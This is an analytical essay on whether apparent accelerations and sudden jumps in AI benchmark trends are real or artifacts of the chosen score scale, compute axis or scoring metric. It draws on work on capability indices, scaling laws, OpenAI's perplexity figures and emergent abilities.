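A kink is real on every smooth scale, because a smooth change of scale can completely straighten a smooth curve but can't remove a kink. However, benchmark data rarely let us distinguish a kink from a sharp curve. Suppose one series rises by 1 unit a year until the end of year 2 and by 2 units a year after that, while the slope of a second, smooth series climbs from 1.12 to 1.88 between year 1.5 and year 2.5. With one model every four months, twelve models cover the period. The two series differ by 0.17 units at year 2 and by less than 0.06 at each of the other eleven points. If the scores scatter by 0.2 units, nobody could tell which series produced them.

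Automatic searches for kinks also produce false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

A sceptic can attribute the bend in the smooth series above to the choice of vertical scale, but only by assuming that the value of one measured unit falls by about 40% within a stretch of 1.5 units, exactly where the bend is. That is easy to believe if a new test entered the index at that point, but otherwise it looks contrived.

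The slope formula also shows how large a speed-up must be before the choice of scale stops mattering. The speed-up in capability equals the speed-up in the measured score times the value of a unit late in the series relative to one early on. If the measured speed triples and late units are worth at least half as much as early ones, capability sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

The answer depends mainly on how much the value of a unit could plausibly vary along the scale. Lewis accepts that some scales are more reasonable than others, since capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. But he doesn't think intuition narrows the choice enough to support claims about speed. The value of a unit certainly varies widely for time horizons. According to the formula above, one extra minute at GPT-5's level is worth 1/48 as much capability as one extra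 minute at GPT-4's.

### Crossing the same interval

No increasing change of scale can alter a comparison of how long two groups of models take to cross the same interval of scores. For example, relabelling 40% and 60% doesn't change the dates when each group reached those scores. This comparison of speeds doesn't require a kink in the curve.

In an invented example, models trained with an old method reach 40% on a test in month 0 and 60% in month 20. Models trained with a new method reach 40% in month 12 and 60% in month 22.

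| Scale | Old method, gain per year | New method, gain per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Log-odds | 0.49 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2 |

The speeds depend on the scale, but their ratio is always 2 because both groups cover the same distance. Similarly, changing the vertical scale doesn't change the ratio of slopes at a kink, because both slopes are measured at the same height.

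A single frontier series doesn't allow this comparison, because it only goes up and so crosses each interval once. Suppose the record on a test rises from 20% to 40% in one year and from 40% to 70% in the next. Progress sped up in percentage points (20, then 30) and in log-odds (0.98, then 1.25), but it slowed down on the logarithm of the score (0.69, then 0.56). The two years cover different intervals, and the data don't show how much progress each interval represents.

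Worse, a frontier series can omit scores needed to compare speeds. In the invented example, if both groups keep gaining points at a constant rate, the new method first takes the record in month 24, at 64%. A chart of records would therefore leave out its whole climb from 40% to 60%. An analyst comparing speeds should keep the scores of models behind the frontier.

Models rarely score exactly 40% or 60%, and estimating the crossing date by drawing a line between two releases makes the result depend on the choice of scale again. Using the first release that scores at least 40% avoids this, but then the result depends on when developers released their models. The later group may also have improved faster because its developers copied known methods, or because the test questions had leaked into its training data. In either case, a ratio of 2 would be a real difference in how fast scores rose,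 but not evidence that the new method speeds up progress in general.

### Can good predictions settle the scale?

Some readers thought Lewis had overstated the difficulty of the problem. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay pointed out that time horizons form a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Lewis answered that such an axis makes the chart easier to read but doesn't establish whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Another commenter said that capability has many dimensions and that we should accept this. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method along these lines, which profiles models on 18 dimensions. More dimensions may describe a model better, but each still needs a unit.

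Lewis suggests that economic indicators such as revenue are the least bad summary, since a dollar has a meaning that an index point lacks. A commenter replied that, by this measure, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. A natural unit makes clear what a trend measures, but extending the trend may still be unsafe.

A commenter on the essay replied that temperature scales are conventions too. Thermometers based on gases and on electrical conductivity can be made to agree at two points and still disagree elsewhere. Engineers work around this by building models that predict the outcomes they need from what they can measure. A similar defence of the ECI would be that an index is useful if it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it.

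The index does fairly well on this test. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The four-skill version of the index predicts held-out scores even better. These results are good evidence that such indices contain real information about models.

Accurate predictions of held-out scores are not evidence that the distances between models are right. We can replace every capability C with some g(C), and adjust the curve that turns capability into scores so that it first undoes g. Every predicted score stays the same, including the held-out ones, but the distances between models change. Predictions can still favour one curve over another if we require all tests to share one simple curve. Lewis notes that chess organisations replaced the normal curve with the logistic in their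 ratings because the logistic better predicted how often weaker players win. AI benchmarks have too few reliable scores near 0% and 100% to choose between the two curves this way.

A commenter on LessWrong also took the agreement between the ECI and time horizons as partial validation. Lewis agreed that it supports a general sense of "more capable". But an R² of 0.85 is weak evidence about the distances between models. Ho and colleagues' formula does link equal steps in capability to equal steps in log horizon, but both scales come from fitting logistic curves, so they share an assumption. Lewis also found that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which contains no distances, so replacing the index with ranks changes little.

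Forecasts over time are a better test, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another, so the two scales give different predictions. For example, we can draw a straight line through GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024) and extend it to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. If the vertical axis is in minutes, the line predicts a horizon of about 62 minutes. If the axis is in capability units, the line predicts 2.54, which the formula converts to about 120 minutes. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 corresponds to 181 minutes, so both predictions were too low, but the one made in capability units was much closer. This is only one forecast from two points, and we would need many more forecasts to choose a scale with confidence. Even then, we would be choosing the scale on which trends are easiest to extend, and equal steps on it might still not be equal steps in capability.

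## Does a break disappear when scores are plotted against compute?

The horizontal axis is also a choice. When scores are plotted by date, the curve bends upward if developers start increasing training compute faster. Researchers measure this compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. The size of the bend depends on how much the extra compute improves capability and how much progress comes from better algorithms and data.

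Ho and colleagues write an AI model's capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of ln F, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Both F and b grow over time, so the chain rule gives

dC/dt = k × d(ln F)/dt + db/dt.

Yearly progress equals the capability gained per unit of log compute (k) times the yearly growth in log compute, plus the yearly gain from algorithms. The central estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 capability units a year for algorithms. If compute grows threefold a year, ln F rises by 1.10 a year and capability by 0.48 units. If compute starts growing tenfold a year, those figures rise to 2.30 and 0.68. Progress is then 1.4 times as fast, although the relation between capability and compute has not changed.

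That kink matters for forecasts by date, because capability does rise faster after it. But the faster rise comes from developers buying more compute rather than from a new method, and it will slow again if they run out of money or chips.

Estimating k is hard because compute and algorithms improved together, so a comparison of models from different years can't tell them apart. Ho and colleagues therefore used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four models built to one recipe, so compute varies within it while the algorithms don't. The families give different answers:

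| Family | k | Gain from algorithms (units a year) | Progress if compute grows 3x a year | Progress if compute grows 10x a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.3 |

The speed-up looks fairly stable, but each estimated gain from algorithms has a wide range. For LLaMA 2, the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.47 units a year, which would put the speed-up anywhere from 1.35 to 1.9. The efficiency figures are even more uncertain. The central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

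Even so, the formula shows that faster growth in compute cannot fully explain a doubling of capability progress. For progress to double from 0.48 to 0.96 units a year through compute alone, compute would have to grow about 53-fold a year instead of threefold. With the LLaMA 2 values, which are the most favourable to the compute explanation, it would still have to grow about 33-fold a year.

Jumps are easier to produce. A developer who trains a model with ten times the compute of its previous one gains 0.39 units at once, about eight months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

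### Replotting can turn a kink upside down

In the example, the upward kink that faster compute growth produces in the plot by date becomes a downward kink when capability is plotted against ln F. Capability rises by 0.44 units per unit of ln F while compute grows threefold a year, but by only 0.30 once compute grows tenfold a year. An analyst might conclude from this plot that the returns to compute had fallen by a third, although k never changed.

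This happens because algorithms keep improving with the calendar. When compute grows faster, less algorithmic progress accompanies each unit of it.

The usual fix is to plot scores against effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by efficiency gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare developers whose budgets grow at different speeds. On that axis, both halves of the example fall on a single line with slope k.

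But if we estimate the algorithmic gains as whatever raw compute doesn't explain, the points will fall on a straight line no matter what happened, and b will absorb any real regime change. We need to estimate the gains separately, for instance by training an old and a new design at several sizes and comparing the two curves. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) does this for a standard design and a modified one. It projects that the standard design would need about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute to match GPT-3's reference scores, if the pattern among small models continues.

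Adding b to the formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues point out that new algorithms might instead raise k, so that compute requirements fall faster for large training runs than for small ones. They didn't have enough data to check. If k can change, a kink on the compute axis could be real.

### How closely do scores follow compute?

All of this is of little use unless capability follows compute. Early work was encouraging. Owen (2024), as summarised by Fogelson and colleagues, fitted logistic functions of log compute to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

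*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined 77 models from 21 families and first reduced eight benchmarks to a few underlying scores. One of these, a weighted average used as a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models. Within each family, it rose in a straight line with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. This fit is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems, because a typical open family has only three to five sizes, and a line usually fits so few rising points well.

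When Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to weaker models from different families and used it to predict the stronger ones, training compute gave far larger errors than benchmark-based scores did. A Llama model and a model trained mostly on code can use the same number of FLOP and have quite different abilities. Ruan and colleagues therefore put models from all families on a common axis, which shows how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to perform as well. This is a kind of effective compute, calculated from benchmark results instead of the training budget.

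Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up well. But the test plotted scores against ability on other benchmarks, so its success shows that scores rise together, and only indirectly that compute drives them. They collected the new models as of 1 September 2024, just before OpenAI released o1-mini, so the test does not cover the most interesting case, which begins with that model.

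*EdgeBench* (2026) reports that scores on individual tasks are often visibly jagged, while the average becomes smoother as more tasks are included. It plots scores against learning time, not training compute, but averaging works the same way on either axis because unrelated jumps on a hundred tasks mostly average out. A sharp bend in one task's scores against log compute is therefore weak evidence of a break in general progress. However, a smooth average can also hide a real jump in one skill.

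### Log-odds may be the wrong scale for compute

A Fisher-Pry plot assumes a logistic curve. Fogelson and colleagues give a simple argument that scores should follow a different S-shaped curve when plotted against log compute. Their argument is based on how a language model produces an answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Suppose that an answer has T tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right. The model's loss, L, is roughly the average of −ln(probability of the right token), leaving out the part that comes from text being unpredictable. The model then gets a typical token right with probability e^(−L), and if we treat the tokens as independent,

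accuracy = e^(−LT).

Scaling laws describe the loss as a power law in compute, L = A F^(−α). Substituting this and taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln(accuracy)) = ln(AT) − α ln F.

So ln(−ln(accuracy)) is linear in log compute. The score itself follows a Gompertz curve, the lopsided S-curve that Krakauer tried fitting to benchmark records. It rises quickly from low scores and approaches the ceiling slowly.

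To see what the wrong scale does, let −ln(accuracy) halve at each step, with the same multiple of compute added every time:

| Step | −ln(accuracy) | Score | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.8% | −3.98 | |
| 1 | 2 | 13.5% | −1.85 | 2.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 36.8% | −0.54 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 88.2% | 2.02 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 93.9% | 2.74 | 0.72 |

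The gain in log-odds shrinks by two-thirds, and most of the drop comes early. Someone who plots scores in log-odds would therefore report a marked slowdown, though the process never changed. Conversely, if the true curve is logistic, with log-odds rising from −4 to 4 in equal steps, then ln(−ln(accuracy)) falls by 0.28 in the first step and 0.98 in the last, so progress seems to speed up more than threefold on that scale.

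The argument for the Gompertz curve is only a sketch. Tokens aren't independent, since one slip early in a solution can ruin everything after it, and there are often many ways to write a correct answer. The predicted rise is also too slow. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for pretraining loss, halving the errors takes about 90 times as much compute. The six steps in the table would then take about 500 billion times as much. Scores on real benchmarks approach their maximum over a far smaller range of compute, so loss on general text must fall more slowly than loss on the tokens that decide a test answer.

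*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) avoids that difficulty by fitting each benchmark separately. The Apple team uses the same formula, −ln(accuracy) = A F^(−α), but estimates A and α from the benchmark scores themselves. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. For multiple-choice tests, they first removed the guessing floor, which they measured by training ten tiny models.

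They then compared this smooth curve with a broken one, which is roughly two straight lines on a log-log plot joined by a bend. The bend's position and sharpness are fitted parameters. They fitted both curves to smaller runs and used them to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points for the smooth curve and 2.5 for the broken one.

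Each curve came closer on six of the twelve tests. The broken curve did much better on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test (an error of 0.4 points against 2.6), and the smooth one did better on GSM8K (5.6 against 8.1). The broken curve has six adjustable parameters and the smooth one has two, but the extra four brought no improvement on average. When the recipe stays fixed and only the scale changes, there is little sign that these curves need a break.

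Other teams predict the loss first and then convert it into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), the conversion had an average relative error of 3.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for one with 13 billion. These figures somewhat understate the method's full error, because they start from the larger models' measured loss and so test only the second stage. Krajewski and colleagues argue that errors from the two stages compound. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* used both stages to predict an average score of 38.4% for a model left out of the fit, which actually scored 38.7%. One close forecast isn't enough to show which method is better, but it does show that a two-stage prediction isn't always far off.

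### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of this kind came in 2023. As Krajewski and colleagues describe it, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's results on the HumanEval programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI extrapolated the mean of the log pass rate, where a problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed.

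That is close to the Gompertz scale, but Krajewski and colleagues average the scores and then take the logarithm, whereas OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem and then averaged. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, Krajewski's method gives −ln(0.5) = 0.69 and OpenAI's gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20. Hard problems weigh much more in OpenAI's version, and a single problem the model never solves makes the average infinite.

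OpenAI's version does work better on a mix of easy and hard problems. If every problem follows its own power law, −ln(pass rate) = A F^(−α), with its own A but the same α, then the average of −ln(pass rate) is also a power law with exponent α, however much the problems vary in difficulty. The log of the average score need not follow a power law, and on a test with a group of easy problems and a group of hard ones, it would show the same false plateau as in the log-odds example.

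The choice of transform can determine whether a forecaster sees a break, but it can't guarantee a regular trend on every problem. OpenAI noted that models sometimes got worse on individual problems as they grew, even while the overall trend was smooth.

### Compute that the axis leaves out

Most estimates of training compute use the rule of thumb that it equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but omits later reinforcement learning and inference compute, which the model uses while answering.

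Reasoning models use a lot of both, so on a chart of capability against pretraining compute they sit well above the old line, and the gap looks like a jump. GPT-5 is an extreme case. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for it than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it scaled up post-training on a smaller model, partly under pressure from competitors. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Plotted by date, the score rises by 0.56 units, but plotted against training compute it falls as compute increases, because GPT-5 is to the left of GPT-4.5.

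With k = 0.168, closing the gap of 0.56 units would normally take exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28, times as much compute. The LLaMA 2 value of k gives 16 times, and the LLaMA 3.1 value gives about 106 times. These estimates are valid only if a slope measured on the Llama families holds for OpenAI's models and reasoning accounts for the whole gain. But roughly 0.15 units of the gain came from about half a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, and subtracting them lowers the central estimate to about 12 times. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved scores as much as a large increase in pretraining compute would have, but the multiple is uncertain by a factor of several.

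A jump on one axis may be a gradual climb on another. Suppose a developer takes a finished language model that scores 20% on a mathematics test and trains it with reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps, during which the score rises steadily to 70%. The developer's chart of score against training steps shows no break. Outsiders, who see only the starting model in spring and the finished one in autumn, report a jump of 50 points. Both descriptions are correct, but only the developer's chart shows that less training would have produced a smaller gain, which matters for predicting whether more training will raise the score further.

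The same holds for inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that scores plotted against the logarithm of inference compute typically form a roughly straight line between about 20% and 80%, and an S-curve over the full range. This is true both for OpenAI's o1 and for systems that simply make many attempts. When o1-mini's score jumped on OTIS Mock AIME, the model was using more inference compute than an ordinary chat model would, which a chart by release date doesn't show.

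Krajewski and colleagues measured how training compute and repeated attempts interact on coding problems that count as solved if any attempt succeeds. For a fixed amount of training compute, −ln(pass rate) fell as a power law in the number of attempts, and it fell more steeply for models with more training. Extra attempts therefore help a better model more. If developers increase both at once, the gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, and a chart that plots scores against only one of them will bend upward.

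The discovery that compute used for reinforcement learning improves scores so much was a regime change, even if every later gain from adding more of it is gradual. Counting all the compute can place reasoning models on a smooth surface, but that is weaker evidence against a break than it sounds.

### Better models or better practice?

Newer models often score higher than older ones with the same training compute. Better algorithms are one explanation. Another is that developers now train models on material resembling the popular tests, such as worked school problems or multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and argue that it confounds comparisons between models. It differs from test leakage because the training data need not include any of the actual test questions.

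Giving all the models the same practice before testing them shows how much of the apparent algorithmic progress was preparation for the test. Suppose old and new models with equal compute score 40% and 55%, then 58% and 60% after training on the same set of practice problems. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 2, so preparation explains most of the apparent progress. If the scores had risen to 58% and 73%, the gap would still be 15 points and preparation would explain none of it.

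A chart of scores against compute can mislead when a new practice spreads quickly. If most developers start adding test-like data in the same year, b rises on every popular benchmark at once, and combining those benchmarks into one index won't show the cause.

### OpenAI's own record of pretraining

When a model's training compute is unknown, one option is to plot its loss, which responds to both compute and algorithms. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, the average of −ln(probability of the right next token) on text kept out of training. GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The typical probability given to the right token (its geometric mean) therefore rose from 37%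 to 40% and then to 47%.

Pachocki writes that reasoning through a chain of thought doesn't lower perplexity, even though it makes models far more capable. The perplexity series therefore works as a control, because the arrival of reasoning models shouldn't show up in it, and apparently it doesn't. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The chart is good evidence against attributing those years' gains to better pretraining.

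The chart then falls steeply in 2026, starting, as thezvi reads it, with GPT-5.3. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems automating the work. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape is an artifact of measurement. Thezvi thinks that is possible but doubts it.

One possible explanation is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so if each new token holds 5% more text, an equally good model will show a 5% higher loss, and GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. An uncorrected switch could hide real improvement in the years after GPT-4 and make the curve look too flat. It wouldn't produce the later fall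 unless the tokenizer changed again. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes the problem by dividing by the amount of text.

The comparison also depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. No model can reach a loss of zero, because some of the text is unpredictable. If we ignore the floor and take logarithms, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is 2.1 times as large as the fall from 0.99 to 0.91. If the floor is 0.6 and we subtract it first, the ratio is 2.9. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a flattening loss curve wouldn't by itself mean that progress was slowing.

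The test set is also narrow, since it consists of OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that the choice of data can distort comparisons with models trained on different material. If OpenAI put a larger share of code into its recent training runs, the loss would fall faster than general ability rose. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023) recommends measuring perplexity across many domains for similar reasons. OpenAI's essay does not include a second series on ordinary prose, which would show whether the 2026 acceleration goes beyond code, or the training compute behind each point, which would make it possible to split the acceleration with the chain rule.

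## Are sudden jumps with model size made by the scoring rule?

Pretraining loss usually falls smoothly as models get larger, but scores on some tasks stay near the guessing level across many model sizes and then rise sharply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported such a jump in arithmetic between the 13-billion-parameter version and the largest, which has 175 billion. The largest version was reliable at two-digit arithmetic and usually right on three-digit problems.

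Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the scores of the smaller ones. Their charts plot scores against training compute. The typical curve runs flat at the level of random guessing and then climbs well above it. These are some of the points at which they saw an ability appear:

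| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Benefit from writing out the steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

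Flat scores across model sizes can mislead, as they did on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat chance once it was large enough.

Factors other than size also matter. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

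Wei and colleagues also suspected the scoring rule. Exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks with jumps, the models' loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where a model makes a single choice.

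### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^50.

| Accuracy per step | Log-odds per step | Expected mistakes | Task success | Log-odds of task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 5 | 0.5% | −5.26 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.5 | 7.7% | −2.48 |
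| 98% | 3.89 | 1 | 36% | −0.56 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.43 |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of tasks it finishes rises from one in 200 to three in five. On a chart of task success, this looks like a new ability appearing suddenly.

Converting task success to log-odds doesn't undo the distortion. The log-odds of success per step rise fairly steadily, by 0.75, 0.95 and 0.70, but the gains in the log-odds of task success shrink from 2.78 to 1.93 to 0.98. So although the underlying skill improves fairly steadily, it seems to take off in the raw score and slow down in the log-odds of task success.

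Taking the 50th root of the success rate on 50-step tasks could undo the jump, because it gives back the accuracy per step, as long as the steps are independent and equally hard. But this only works if the score is above zero, since no change of axis can separate two models that both score zero. Suppose one model gets 80% of steps right and its successor gets 90%. On a test of 100 tasks, the first will almost certainly finish none, and the successor has about a 60% chance of finishing none either.

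Scoring each of the 5,000 steps individually would easily separate 80% accuracy from 90%, because the gap would be about 14 times its standard error. The fix is therefore a finer score that records partial success, since changing the axis can't recover information that the old score discarded.

### Changing the metric on the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this mechanism explains many of the reported jumps. They use the same formula as Fogelson and colleagues, but with model size in place of compute. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is fully right with probability p^L, and p rises smoothly as models grow. The rise also looks more abrupt because a low success rate is indistinguishable from zero on a small test, and because developers train few very large models, which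 leaves wide gaps between the points.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had four versions of GPT-3, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and the improvement became gradual.

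Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions. On the larger test, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is what p^L predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer. The table from Wei and colleagues also fits this pattern, since it took larger models to do longer sums, though longer sums may just be harder.

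This is good evidence that exact-match scoring hid partial skill in the smaller models. It is weaker evidence that the skill grew smoothly, because the largest version is 26 times the size of the second largest, and a gradual rise and a jump can look alike when model sizes are that far apart.

The next test used BIG-Bench results that a co-author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had labelled by hand as emergent. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any of these jumps, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92%. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if many BIG-Bench tasks use those two, because a widely used metric would show many jumps even if it caused none.

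Rescoring the same task avoids that problem. The multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. If a question has two options and the probability of the right one rises from 45% to 49%, 51% and 55% as models grow, the grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared error of that probability falls steadily, from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from the grade to the Brier score, which is based on such squared errors, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

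Chance may also have contributed. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations, and a few will show a jump by luck.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with models that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when every character in a short sequence was right. These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

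The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows for real ones. In an article by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer attributed the mirage solely to the choice of metric. The experiments support the paper's more cautious claim better than his.

### Thresholds that survive a finer score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists objected that the metric argument doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks.

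Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

The threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the right option. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that knows nothing and always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5. A model that knows nothing and puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, because it is less overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the answers.

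Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and conclude that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. They had to assume that the published Brier scores were averaged over the number of options, so this conclusion is less certain than the one from their own experiment.

What they found is a kink, since the scores climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold. It would still be there on an axis of model size, because loss changes smoothly with size. They write the relation between loss and size as

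L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss floor. If the ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). A forecaster who knows η can predict that size, but models above the threshold loss give no hint of what η is.

Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval. They scored GSM8K by exact match, which is most likely to create a false threshold on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as these. Their loss value of 2.2 also depends on their tokenizer and training text, so it can't be used as a threshold for other developers' models.

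In some simpler cases, a threshold is certain. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers, and treats it as a strong counterexample to the mirage claim. The task does show that not every such jump comes from the metric, but Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every jump did. One artificial task is also weak evidence of how often large models meet such limits.

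### Two clusters of training runs

Most charts of score against size use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs mostly succeeding on the test and others mostly failing.

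An invented example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose a successful run scores 80%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

The average score rises in a straight line, but a researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 80%. In most other cases, the score jumps up and later falls back. The jump is real in the sense that the model at size 4 can do something that the model at size 3 can't. But the size at which it appears is partly luck, and in another set of runs it might appear at size 2.

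Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two clusters remained. They also found a real threshold. No run succeeded on the longer numbers until the models had at least three layers or, when the number of layers was fixed, at least two attention heads per layer. Some runs succeeded as soon as models reached that minimum, but most still failed, so a chart with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

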